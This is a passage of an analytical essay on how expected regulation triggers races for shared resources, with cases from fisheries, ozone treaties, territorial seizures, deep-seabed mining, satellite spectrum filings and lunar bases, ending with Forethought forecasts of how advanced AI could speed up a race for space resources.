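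The rush is also puzzling in theory. Where anyone may fish, boats should keep arriving until no profit is left, so a coming ban should give nobody a reason to fish more. McDermott and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Boats may not yet have fished the area down to that point. Kiribati also controlled access, partly through an agreement under which Pacific island states limit the days that some tuna boats may fish. Finally, some fleets knew these waters so well that they had something close to a private claim on them. The fleets that already fished there most accounted for most of the increase, which supports this last explanation.

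If these answers are right, a threatened ban may cause the biggest rush among those who already have privileged access. For a resource beyond national borders, those would be the few states and companies with working equipment.

The effect could be weaker in international talks, because a state may doubt that a treaty will take effect and can refuse to join, whereas a landowner knows that the government can enforce its rules. In the timber example, a 5% chance of restrictions creates an expected loss of 4, too little to justify cutting early at a cost of 10. A 50% chance creates an expected loss of 40, which does justify it. So a proposal may cause a large rush, but only if states find it credible.

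### Announcing a rule without starting a rush

The simplest remedy is to give less warning. McDermott and colleagues recommend spending less time designing policy for marine reserves, although officials need time to consult people and win their support. Governments would also find this hard to do internationally. The treaties on Antarctica, space and the sea took between seven and 28 years from proposal to entry into force, and everyone could watch the negotiations. Fast technological change makes it even harder to give short enough notice. A two-year warning is harmless if a lunar lander takes five years to build, but not if a state can buy one in six months.

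A second remedy is to back-date the baseline, measuring each party's share or duty from a date before the talks became serious. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals in September 1987, they based the required cuts on 1986 levels, so a country gained little by making more in 1987. They were less careful in 2007, when they based developing countries' phase-out of HCFCs, a later group of these chemicals, on the average of 2009 and 2010 levels. This gave those countries more than a year in which raising output could earn them a larger allowance.

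Fisheries face the same problem when regulators plan to base catch shares on past catches, because crews can fish harder to build up a record. American regulators often publish a "control date" and warn that catches after it may not count.

Negotiators can also set a cut-off date and deny credit for later claims, as the Antarctic Treaty does for territory. Suppose a state sees a 50% chance of a treaty under which it would lose 80, and can protect itself by spending 10 to make a claim now. If the treaty would respect the claim, claiming now avoids an expected loss of 40. If negotiators will disregard claims made after the cut-off with probability *q*, the expected loss avoided falls to 40 × (1 − *q*), which is less than the 10 spent once *q* exceeds three-quarters. A cut-off can therefore discourage early claims without being certain to hold, as long as states think it very probably will.

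Cut-off dates are easier to enforce against landowners than against states. A court can disregard a late claim whether or not its owner agrees, but a state that claimed after the date can stay out of the treaty. The states most able to stay out are often the ones whose membership matters most, so negotiators may be tempted to accept their late claims. Companies also have a reason to spend before the next rules are ready if they expect the easier terms that the 1994 seabed agreement gave to early investors.

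States can at least agree to a pause while they negotiate, as Antarctic Treaty members did over minerals in 1977. A pause removes the incentive to hurry only if states that break it gain nothing in the final deal.

### How states take land from each other

The best data on governments themselves concern land that another state already holds or claims. According to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018), the political scientist Dan Altman found 112 cases between 1918 and 2016 in which a state took territory by fait accompli, and only 13 in which a coercive threat led another state to hand territory over. Altman counted public threats, so he may have missed some private ones, but there would have to be a great many of these to close the gap.

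States also prefer places where ownership is unclear. In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015), Altman found that two-thirds of seizures targeted what he calls gray areas, such as islands between two countries or uncertain borders. Moving into one of these places is less likely to provoke a war. By this reasoning, a seabed deposit or lunar crater that nobody owns should be an even easier target. But because no rival would see its own territory as under attack, a claimant may not need to act by surprise.

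Altman's new book, *Taking Territory*, extends the count to 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024. *Dan Altman* (2026), the Dickey Center's summary of the book, explains that large conquests have become less common since 1945, while small seizures have continued. States now usually take a small area and then try to avoid war, but they sometimes miscalculate, and such mistakes have started many of the wars since 1945.

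Seizing land does not guarantee keeping it. In roughly a third of cases, the state that lost the land made no immediate attempt to recover it, but most of those that did try succeeded. *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War* (O'Mahoney, 2024) notes that other states often refuse to recognise the outcome of a war as lawful, so even a successful seizure may not bring legal title. The lack of title matters more to a state that wants investors for a mine than to one that wants a military outpost.

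The motives behind these seizures fit the argument about technology poorly. *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* (Altman and Lee, 2022) concludes that the material value of land largely fails to explain why disputes have escalated since 1945. States more often take territory to be seen taking it, often because military officers hope to advance their careers. A dissertation on the same subject, *Land Grabs are Domestic Politics by Other Means*, finds that political turmoil at home makes seizures more likely. If these explanations are right, states could make some future claims on the Moon more for prestige than for ice or metals, and better rules for sharing the resources would not prevent those claims.

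Few of the cases in these data followed a new technology that put land within reach. We can therefore learn from them how states seize land, but very little about how many more attempts faster technological change would cause. The data also omit states that could have seized land and chose not to. Nobody has counted these states, though their number matters most for the claim that states defect when they can.

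### Fear of a rival's growth, and fear of inspectors

Leaders can be tempted to attack a rival before it grows stronger only if they expect it to do so, so testing whether states act this way requires a measure of leaders' expectations. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, built a statistical model to forecast states' future power and used its forecasts in place of those expectations. When the model forecast a better chance of a state winning a future war, the state's rival was more likely to start a war against it. This finding supports Fearon and Powell's theory with data on real wars, whereas Tingley's evidence came only from laboratory experiments with students.

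However, a model's forecast may differ from what leaders believed, and fast-growing states may also behave in ways that provoke attacks. Secrecy may matter too. *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War* argues that the threat of a preventive attack deters a state from arming if rivals would be sure to notice, so the danger comes from programmes they might fail to detect.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that states seldom agree to limit weapons, even when both sides would save money, because the inspections needed to catch cheating can also show the inspecting side where and how to attack. A state that must reveal a great deal to prove it is keeping the deal may prefer to keep arming. Coe and Vaynman support this with three cases: Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. They estimate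 that these cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

That makes the cases important, but three are not a statistical test. The problem should also be milder for claims to land or minerals, because a rival can watch a mining ship or a lunar base from a distance without learning much about the owner's defences. A promise not to develop the rockets or robots that make a claim possible would be harder to check, because inspectors would have to enter factories that may also serve the military.

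## Claims now being made on the seabed, in orbit and on the Moon

By late November 2026, no company had begun commercial mining on the international seabed and nobody had mined the Moon, but low Earth orbit was already filling with satellites.

### A deadline for the mining code

In June 2021 the Pacific island state of Nauru tried to hurry the negotiations over seabed mining by invoking a two-year rule in the 1994 agreement that governs it. Under this rule, when a state announces that a company it sponsors intends to apply for a mining contract, the International Seabed Authority has two years to finish its rules for mining. If it misses the deadline, its Council must still consider the application and may approve it provisionally. Nauru sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. NORI has a contract with the Authority to explore for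 nodules in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico.

The deadline for rules passed in July 2023 with none adopted. The Council declared that nobody should mine until the rules existed, then set a target of 2025 and missed that too. NORI did not apply to mine. Urgency speeds up bargaining in Fearon's model, but it did not bring agreement here.

The Authority has been working on these rules, known as the mining code, since 2014. In March 2026 its secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, said she wanted to finish them by the end of the year, partly in reaction to American plans, according to Grist's *Indigenous rights, the environment, and international law*. By July that was no longer feasible. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that members had still not settled how to share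 the income, or whether the code would cover only nodules or also the minerals in underwater mountains and hot vents. The Council will resume in March 2027.

Some governments are in no hurry because they do not want mining at all. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) counted 46 countries calling for a moratorium or a precautionary pause at the end of the July session, while Space Daily had put the number at 37 at an earlier session. These states argue that nobody yet knows how much lasting damage mining would do to life on the ocean floor. They lose nothing when the talks drag on, so the code is unfinished partly because technology has moved faster than negotiators and partly because of what looks like Deadlock. China, which is among those pressing for progress, argued in July against endlessly lengthening the list of standards that must be ready before companies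 can apply.

Most companies have responded to the missing rules by slowing down. Many have spent much less on exploration than they planned and told the International Seabed Authority that they were waiting for its mining code. Unlike companies in a claim race, they lose little by waiting, because they already have exclusive rights to explore their areas. Fishers with guaranteed shares of the catch likewise have less reason to race than fishers competing for an undivided stock.

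### An American permit for the same seabed

The Metals Company turned to American law instead. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters. The order relies on the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, which Congress passed as a stopgap while governments were negotiating the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The act lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American citizens and companies to explore and mine the international seabed, but disclaims any American sovereignty over it. A permit can therefore keep other American firms out of an area, but it isn't binding on Chinese firms.

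The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied within days. On 21 January 2026 NOAA changed its rules to let companies seek an exploration licence and a mining permit together, and the next day the subsidiary filed a combined application. It covers about 65,000 square kilometres, up from 25,000 in the first application. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) notes that part of this area overlaps areas that NORI and a Tonga-sponsored sister company are exploring under contract with the Authority. At least three other companies have applied for American exploration licences in the same zone.

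NOAA found the combined application fully compliant with the act on 28 April, according to Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026), and accepted public comments until 19 October. The next step is certification, for which the company must show it has the money, equipment and expertise to do the work. NOAA had planned to decide on certification by the end of October but now expects to do so by mid-December, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026). Even after certification, NOAA would have to write an environmental impact statement, invite more comments and decide on the permit before any mining could begin.

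The company told investors in the spring that it expected the whole process to end by March 2027. NOAA's Erik Noble was more cautious in November, telling an industry conference that the agency would issue its first mining permit within 12 months, according to van Dyke's *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*. NOAA has issued exploration licences before, but never a permit for commercial extraction, according to Mondaq's *NOAA Finalizes Changes To Deep Seabed Mining Regulations*.

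A second application from The Metals Company, to explore but not mine another 122,000 square kilometres, has got further. NOAA certified it in May 2026. Conservation groups sued on 30 September, alleging that the agency had withheld studies and other documents that the public had a right to see (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)).

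The United States is also leasing seabed in its own waters, where no international claim is at stake. On 19 November it auctioned two areas off American Samoa. Common Dreams' *Defying Judge and Risking 'Irreversible' Biodiversity Loss* reports that a start-up was the only bidder and won both leases at the $3 million minimum. The leases allow surveys, not mining. Haddock expected bidders in such an auction to push the price up to the value of the resource. A single bid at the minimum suggests few companies think these minerals are worth much yet, although a court ruling against the government's environmental review three days earlier may have deterred others.

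### Is unilateral mining a breach or a gap?

The United States argues that mining the deep seabed is a freedom of the high seas, like fishing, and that a convention it never joined cannot take that freedom away. Opponents reply that the common heritage principle has become customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. American practice gives them some support, because the United States has long observed the convention as a statement of customary law, according to Perkins Coie's *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point* (2026), though it has made an exception for the mining rules.

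Carvalho warned in March 2025 that any unilateral mining would violate international law. China's foreign ministry took the same position after Trump's order. China sponsors five of the Authority's exploration contracts, more than any other state, so it also has an interest in keeping the Authority's permission valuable.

Most of this dispute concerns who owns the nodules, but Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, asks who is responsible for the damage when mining stirs up clouds of sediment that drift across licence boundaries. Mathlouthi argues that even if the United States can avoid the convention's rules for sharing out minerals by staying out of it, customary law still requires the country to prevent pollution and to assess environmental harm beforehand.

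The obligations of the companies and their sponsors are clearer than those of the United States. NORI and its Tongan sister have signed contracts with the Authority, and their sponsors, Nauru and Tonga, belong to the convention. In July 2025 the Council opened an inquiry into whether contractors were meeting their obligations. In June 2026 the two companies brought a case against the Authority in the Seabed Disputes Chamber, a special court under the convention, and asked the court to halt the inquiry.

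The Chamber did not halt the inquiry, but on 18 July it ordered the Authority to follow due process and to explain its questions so that NORI could answer them properly (International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry*, 2026). Nauru's government called this a decision in NORI's favour, PINA reports, while Greenpeace stressed that the Chamber had found no violation of NORI's rights. The main case is still undecided.

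Two days after the order, the Council extended NORI's exploration contract by five years because the company had met the criteria for renewal. The Metals Company can therefore keep its place under the international regime while it seeks an American permit for some of the same seabed, and wait to see under which regime it can mine first. If applying to NOAA had cost it the contract, it would have had to weigh the permit against the contract. The Council may have had little legal choice, but it gave up the most obvious penalty it could impose.

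The seabed nodules are technically within reach, since The Metals Company brought up about 3,000 tonnes in a trial in 2022. The company has yet to show that it can do this at a profit, and it is still developing its commercial collection system and looking for plants to process the metal.

It is also uncertain whether the first taker could keep its gains. Nobody can put a nodule back once it has been mined, but the convention bars its members from recognising rights to minerals recovered outside its rules. Some of the Authority's 172 member states could also act against firms within their jurisdiction, such as Allseas, the Swiss-Dutch company that has agreed to supply the mining technology. Investors do not seem very worried so far. The Metals Company's shares rose 13% on the morning it announced NOAA's new timetable, as Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining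 Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports.

The rules are late, but not because technology moved fast. Pardo gave his warning in 1967, so this coordination window has lasted nearly sixty years. American policy changed in 2025, as officials worried about China's hold on metals. China refined 78% of the world's cobalt in 2024. No state has yet taken anything, so the fourth link is still an open question. The United States is preparing to defect. If it does, it will claim to have used a gap in the rules, but most of the convention's members will accuse it of breaking them.

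### Reserving a place in orbit

Satellites need radio frequencies as well as room in orbit. Two satellites that use the same frequency in the same part of the sky can interfere with each other, so governments register their plans with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. Companies can file only through a government. The date of each filing sets its place in the queue, and later filers have to coordinate with earlier ones and adjust their systems to avoid interfering with theirs.

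A filing gives a right to protection from interference, but not ownership of an orbit. That right can be worth a great deal, and a government can obtain it long before anyone builds a satellite. In 1988 the Pacific kingdom of Tonga began filing for 16 positions in geostationary orbit, far more than it could use itself, intending to rent them out. Other users protested, and Tonga ended up with about six.

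One of the ITU's two defences against this kind of speculation is a plan that reserves at least one geostationary position for every country, including countries with no satellites, in certain parts of the spectrum. Because latecomers are guaranteed a share, countries are under less pressure to file early. No such plan exists for low orbits, where most new satellites are going.

The other defence is a time limit. A filing lapses unless the operator begins using the frequencies within seven years. This is a real test for a single geostationary satellite, but it used to be almost none for a constellation, because one working satellite could secure priority for thousands that had not been launched. In 2019 governments agreed on milestones for large constellations in the main commercial frequency bands. An operator must have a tenth of its satellites in orbit nine years after filing, half after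 12 years and all of them after 14. An operator that misses the first milestone can keep priority for up to ten times the number of satellites it has launched. At the second milestone the limit falls to twice that number, and at the third to the number actually in orbit.

The table applies these milestones to two constellations for which China filed at the end of December 2025. Each would have 96,714 satellites.

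| Deadline | Satellites that China would need in orbit to keep both filings in full |
|---|---|
| December 2032 | 2 (one for each constellation) |
| December 2034 | about 19,300 |
| December 2037 | about 96,700 |
| December 2039 | about 193,400 |

If China had launched only 2,000 of the satellites by the end of 2034, it could still keep priority for 20,000. A speculative filing can hold its place for nine years at very little cost, but then it shrinks quickly. These rules require effective occupation with a long grace period, and they penalize filing for too many satellites much more than filing too early.

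### A million satellites on paper

These filings cover far more satellites than anyone has launched. In 2023, Andrew Falle and colleagues reported in *Science* that governments had filed for more than a million satellites between 2017 and 2022. Rwanda alone had filed for over 300,000. At the start of 2026, about 14,000 working satellites were in orbit.

In January 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator, for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as orbital data centres. This request was for a national licence and did not itself place the satellites in the ITU's queue.

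| Constellation | Satellites proposed | In orbit at the start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's orbital data centres | up to 1,000,000 | 0 |
| China's two filings of December 2025 | 193,428 | 0 |
| Starlink, SpaceX's internet service | about 42,000 | over 9,000 |
| Guowang, a Chinese state network | about 13,000 | over 100 |
| Qianfan, a network backed by Shanghai | about 15,000 | over 100 |

SpaceX's record makes its plan more credible than Rwanda's, but does not make a constellation of a million satellites credible. If satellites in low orbit last about five years, a constellation that size would need 200,000 replacements a year, or nearly 550 a day. SpaceX also asked the FCC to waive its deployment milestones, which normally require half a constellation within six years of approval and the rest within nine. It would not need a waiver if it expected to meet them. SpaceX might request a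 very large number even if it does not expect to launch that many, either to leave room to grow or to make rivals plan around it.

China's motives for its filings are just as hard to determine. The filings may reflect a real programme, an attempt to hold a place in the queue before American satellites fill it, or both. Filing is so cheap that a government has good reason to do it in either case. Suppose a filing costs 1 and would be worth 200 if the constellation proved feasible. A government that put the chance of that at one in a hundred would still expect a net gain of 1. The size of a filing therefore shows very little about what the government intends to build.

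The first link is strongest in orbit. The resource is reachable, valuable and in daily use, and cheap rockets are clearly the reason. The second link holds only while the operator keeps launching, because a constellation in low orbit disappears within years if its satellites aren't replaced. An operator that keeps paying for replacements can hold its place indefinitely.

The third link fits badly here. Rules for frequencies existed decades before the large constellations did, and governments tightened them in 2019, only about five years after the first wave of big filings and while launch technology was changing fast. They could do this because the ITU already held a conference every few years that had the power to revise its regulations. The rules don't cover how many satellites an orbit can safely hold, and no international body allocates that capacity, although collisions could make some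 altitudes dangerous for everyone.

States are hurrying to use orbit without breaking rules. Neither the United States nor China needs an unusual legal argument, because the Outer Space Treaty leaves space free for all states to use and both countries file through the same agency. But they disagree about what careful use requires. In December 2021 China complained to the United Nations that its space station had twice manoeuvred to avoid Starlink satellites, and it reminded the United States that governments are responsible for what their companies do in space. The United States replied that it had seen no significant risk of collision.

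Much of the hurry comes from the rule that gives priority to whoever files first. The FCC softens this rule for companies that want to serve the American market. Companies that apply in the same round share the spectrum on equal terms, and earlier rounds lose their protection against later ones after ten years, much like Haddock's expiring title. Under a rule like this, a government that misses a deadline by a week loses much less, so it has less reason to file before it knows what it wants to build.

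### Owning the ice but not the ground

The contest for the Moon centres on its south pole. Some craters there get no sunlight and contain frozen water, which could supply drinking water, oxygen and rocket fuel. A few nearby ridges get sunlight for long periods, which could provide steady power. The Space Review's *Strategic celestography and lunar competition* explains that this combination makes a few places much more valuable than the rest of the surface. Rivals have a reason to hurry because there are so few good sites.

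The 2015 American law on owning resources extracted in space also disclaims any sovereignty over the places they come from. Japan passed a similar law in 2021. The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the United States launched in 2020, also state that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. By the autumn of 2026, 76 countries had signed the accords, 17 of them that year, according to International Business Times Australia's *Who Owns the Moon?*. China and Russia have not signed.

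American lawyers often compare the Moon to the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the water. Darik News' *Кой притежава Луната?* reports that others compare it to the deep seabed, reasoning that if states may mine one common heritage, they may mine another. The seabed comparison also supports opponents of lunar mining, because the convention allows seabed mining only under a contract from an international body, and no such body exists for the Moon.

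The Artemis Accords are not legally binding, but signatures on them still matter because if enough governments act as though private companies may own lunar ice, that reading of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty becomes harder to challenge, much as the 200-mile limit at sea did. Critics say the United States is using the Accords to bypass the United Nations. The UN committee on outer space has been discussing rules for space resources, but it works by consensus and progress has been slow.

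China has also joined the 1967 treaty and accepts the ban on territorial claims. It favours settling the rules on resources through the United Nations, where the United States has less influence than in a group it founded. Meanwhile, China is building its own coalition. It leads the International Lunar Research Station with Russia, a planned base at the Moon's south pole that 17 countries have committed to join. China and Russia have also agreed to work on a nuclear power station for the base.

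### Safety zones and a reactor

The Accords allow safety zones around lunar operations. A country that runs a mine or a base announces an area in which others' activities could cause harmful interference, and others give notice and coordinate before they enter. One real hazard is the dust thrown up by a landing rocket, which can damage equipment some distance away because there is no air to slow it. Under the Accords, a zone should be no larger than the operation requires and should end when the operation does, and signatories promise to respect the principle of free access.

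However, a temporary zone would never end if the base it surrounds is permanent. If a country asked others to stay one kilometre away from its reactor, the zone would cover about three square kilometres. That is a tiny part of the Moon, but it might include an entire sunlit ridge. The country could use that ground for decades without owning it.

In August 2025 Sean Duffy, then acting head of NASA, ordered the agency to speed up plans for a reactor on the Moon, aiming for 2030. In his directive, he cited Chinese and Russian plans for a lunar reactor and warned that the first country to install one could declare a "keep-out zone" that would hinder an American base. This is almost pure preemption, because the United States is hurrying in response to what it expects its rivals to do.

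Duffy's warning also fits poorly with the American legal case, and makes more sense as a prediction about power than as a reading of the treaty. If a safety zone is only a request to coordinate, China could not lawfully use one to keep Americans out, and there would be little to fear. But if safety zones would exclude others in practice, American ones would too, and they would start to look like the appropriation that the 1967 treaty forbids.

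In March 2026 NASA's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, set aside a planned space station in lunar orbit to concentrate on a base at the Moon's south pole. The programme would cost about $20 billion, with about 25 launches by 2029 and a permanent outpost by 2032. Senator Ted Cruz said a bill then before Congress would direct NASA to build the base "so that we can get there before China does". China aims to land astronauts on the Moon by 2030 and planned to send a robotic mission, Chang'e-7, in 2026 to look for ice.

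These dates deserve some scepticism, since the first American landing at the lunar south pole has slipped from 2024 to 2028. Each delay gives states more time to agree on rules, but governments that believe the official timetable will act as if they had little time.

### A moratorium for the Moon?

In a *Global Environmental Politics* article that the press covered in November 2026, Florian Rabitz and Utrecht University's Xiao-Shan Yap call for a temporary moratorium on the industrial use of the Moon. This would be a strong early rule, although Rabitz's theory of technology regulation expects early rules to be weak. It would exempt only strictly justified scientific missions, according to bb.lv's *Луна — не Дикий Запад* (2026). Rabitz and Yap fear irreversible damage to the lunar environment and to future science, as *Don't turn the moon into the Wild West, scientists warn* (Pultarova, 2026)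 also reports. Rabitz adds that whoever first builds large infrastructure will start to entrench its position and define exclusive zones. The pause would give governments time to agree on environmental standards and on who should benefit.

Rabitz and Yap use the Antarctic mining ban as their precedent. It is encouraging that the treaty members agreed to hold off on mining in 1977 and that the pause lasted until they had permanent rules. But no member had a mine planned in Antarctica, whereas the United States and China have budgets, contractors and dates for the Moon. These two states also hold nearly all the capacity to use the Moon, which makes agreement harder according to Rabitz's own theory. He and Yap concede that restraining them will be difficult.

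An expected moratorium could also start the rush it is meant to prevent, just as fishing fleets rushed to fish around the Phoenix Islands before the area closed. The danger is smaller on the Moon because nobody can build a mine there in 16 months, which is how long the fleets had. It would grow if negotiators exempted bases built before the moratorium began.

Tuccille (2026), a supporter of lunar industry, argues in *In Space, Regulators Seek To Boldly Go Where No Bureaucrat Has Gone* that the Moon is a dead place with nothing to disrupt, and that investors should be free to look for profits there. Tuccille's example is Interlune, an American start-up that has helped develop a prototype excavator meant to process 100 tonnes of lunar soil an hour. Interlune hopes to sell helium-3, a gas that is rare on Earth, and has a contract to supply some to the US Air Force. Tuccille's argument addresses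 environmental damage, but not the risk that some operators could take the few good ridges and exclude others.

Bleddyn Bowen, who teaches astropolitics at Durham University, thinks governments will not settle these questions soon. Nobody knows how much of any resource the Moon has or how to mine it profitably, so in his view the stakes are still too low to force a solution. Darik News quotes him as calling the current situation a grey area that everyone is happy with for now.

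If he is right, the first link does not yet hold on the Moon, because machines can reach the ice but no one can use it commercially. The second link is plausible, since whoever built a station could keep the site in practice, but nobody has tested it. Existing rules cover ownership of land but not resources or the exclusion of others. No state has broken the 1967 treaty. The United States has used gaps in the treaty, and China could do the same by building its own base, without signing anything new.

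Low stakes would also make an agreement easier to accept. A government gives up little today by agreeing to limit the size of safety zones or to give others the right to share a sunlit ridge, because it does not know which ridges matter or who will reach them first. If Chang'e-7 or a later mission finds thick ice beside one ridge, governments will know what there is to divide and which of them is closest to it.

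## Forecasts of what advanced AI would do to the race for resources

Governments have had decades to negotiate over the deep seabed because mining technology and metal markets developed slowly. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in their Forethought paper that advanced AI could leave governments without that time, and that the first state to benefit could occupy most of the resources beyond Earth before others can follow.

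Nothing has happened yet that could confirm or refute these forecasts. The detailed estimates are judgements and cost models, and nearly all come from one research institute, Forethought, whose researchers often write together. Moorhouse co-wrote three of the main papers.

### A century of progress in a decade

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year worldwide. In March 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the research effort AI could supply was growing at least 25-fold a year, because the computing power available to run models was growing 2.5-fold a year and the amount needed to run a model of given ability was falling tenfold. This growth hardly affects total research effort while AI contributes little of it. But once AI systems together match all human researchers, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think likely within twenty years, the total would grow at roughly AI's rate.

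Adding researchers brings diminishing returns, because the easier discoveries come first and people duplicate each other's work. Allowing for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress at the recent pace would fit into ten years if total research effort grew about 600-fold, which means nearly doubling every year. Even in their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade. Because laboratories and experiments cannot multiply as fast as software, they then raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, which the conservative scenario still exceeds by a factor of about a thousand. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

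The margin for error is smaller in a race to claim resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that overall progress is an average, so fast fields such as mathematics can make up for slow ones such as drug development. But a state that wants to mine an asteroid needs rockets, robots and refineries that work in a vacuum, and engineers have to build and test these however fast mathematics advances. If this hardware develops slowly, governments might see a century of progress in software but only a decade or two of progress in space technology.

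MacAskill and Moorhouse describe today's general-purpose robots as very clumsy, but expect them to improve quickly because AI would both design and control them. Human labour now limits how fast factories can multiply. If robots could do nearly all of the work, factories could build more factories, and output might double every few years or even every few months.

Industry growing at that rate would soon have uses for the metals and sunlight beyond Earth. A country with a brief lead could put its machines on the Moon and the asteroids without attacking anyone. Its rivals would fall behind without becoming poorer, so they would have a weaker excuse to use force. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want clear rules in advance, because other countries would be more likely to stop a grab in time if it plainly broke international law.

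They extend the argument to other stars. Launching ten billion one-kilogram probes at 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun gives off in a minute. They think a settled star system is easier to defend than to attack. If so, the first division of the stars might never change.

### Twelve doublings in a year

In a two-part interview with 80,000 Hours in 2024, Carl Shulman described how a short lead could become permanent. He imagined a state releasing robotic machinery that copies itself. If the machinery doubles 12 times in a year, the state ends the year with 4,096 times as much. A rival one year behind might find the first state's robots already on the Moon and all the asteroids, and would have far too little equipment to remove them by force.

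The result depends heavily on the doubling time. The table below applies Shulman's arithmetic to other cases and gives the factor by which the leader is ahead when its rival starts.

| Time to double | Lead of six months | Lead of one year | Lead of two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 64 | 4,096 | about 17 million |
| Three months | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| One year | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |

Suppose both states' robots then keep doubling at the same rate until nothing is left to claim. A leader that started with 4,096 times as many robots as its rival takes all but about 0.02% of the resource. If it started with only twice as many, it takes two-thirds, which still leaves its rival a large share.

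Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), estimated that physical capital would double about once a year just after AGI arrives, which corresponds to the bottom row of the table. He later added that much faster doubling was more plausible if AI software had first improved itself a great deal. These doubling times are guesses, because nobody has yet built a factory that can copy itself from raw materials.

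### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Davidson asked whether the country that leads in AI could come to dominate the world economy without breaking any international norm. For the past century or so, economies have grown roughly exponentially, and a country twice as rich as another stays twice as rich if both grow at the same rate. If AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn its output into more labour, which produces more output. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets bigger, so the larger economy grows faster than the smaller one.

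Davidson describes this with the equation *Y* = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is a country's initial output, *t* is the time elapsed and *k* determines how fast output grows. The example below uses invented figures, in which *k* is 0.01 and country A starts with twice the output of country B.

| Year | A's output | B's output | A's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.3 | 75% |
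| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 86% |
| 49 | 100 | 2.0 | 98% |

In year 50 the formula gives A infinite output, so it can describe growth only until some physical limit slows it down.

Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest, because countries that trade freely grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the countries that produce the other three-quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to pull away. Davidson thinks the leader in AI could reach that share. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he suggests a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70%. (Multiplying the ratio of American to foreign output by eight, from 1:3 to 8:3, gives a similar figure; a share of a quarter cannot itself rise eightfold.) The United States and its allies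 already produce more than half of world output.

No country makes everything it needs, and cutting off trade would be expensive. Advanced chips, for example, depend on specialised firms in many countries. Davidson answers that if a break in trade cut every country's output by two-thirds, the leading country would keep its share of world output and could soon grow enough to make up the loss. Threatening to cut off trade might be enough to win it favourable terms.

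Davidson finds the spread of technology a much better objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, as China and Japan did in the twentieth century. A leader could try to stop this, but its own companies would want to sell abroad. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI systems would probably earn the most by helping foreign manufacturers, for example by telling German workers how to build better robots in German factories, and those robots would then be in Germany. Davidson concludes that one country could outgrow the rest only through a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology at home, which might come from an alliance against authoritarian states or from a small group that had seized power.

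Would-be members of such an alliance also have a reason to hesitate, because they could later be shut out themselves. If 51 of 100 equal partners shut out the other 49 and outgrow them, 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a common ideology could overcome this fear.

A country with 60% of world output could become dominant by rushing into space if being first lets it take 90% of the solar system's resources. If it can take only 60%, its relative position would not change. Davidson leaves open which of these would happen. Even a proportional division could make a temporary lead permanent, though. A country that briefly produced 90% of world output would lose that lead once others had copied its technology, unless it had already taken 90% of the solar system's resources.

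Davidson calls the post speculative and sets aside the possibility that other countries would intervene by force. He also notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much. If they are right, the larger economy would not pull away.

### What it would cost to come second

*Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* (Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse, 2026) examines whether the first state into space could keep others from following. Military planners have often estimated the cost of satellites that shoot down missiles, but Stone and colleagues know of no earlier estimate of the cost of keeping other states out of space.

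Stone and colleagues first consider what a leader could do without force, which they call soft lock-out. The leader could fill the most useful orbits with data centres and claim the best sites on the Moon. Some orbits keep a satellite in almost constant sunlight, so a square metre there yields five to seven times as much usable solar energy as on the ground. A follower would have to use worse orbits and sites. They estimate that this would add $49–73 billion to the cost of a presence in space comparable to the leader's, a premium of roughly 5–7% on a total of about $1 trillion.

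They consider the extra cost of coming second, about 7%, small. By Fudenberg and Tirole's reasoning, it gives states little reason to race for these assets. The estimate would be too low if a few lunar sites proved irreplaceable.

Filling orbits with data centres also makes sense only if the data centres are profitable. In *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026) compare the cost of solar power in orbit with the cost of power on Earth. At today's launch price of about $1,500 a kilogram, power in orbit is more expensive. It would cost the same as off-grid power on Earth if the launch price fell to around $250 a kilogram, and less than power from every current source on Earth at around $50.

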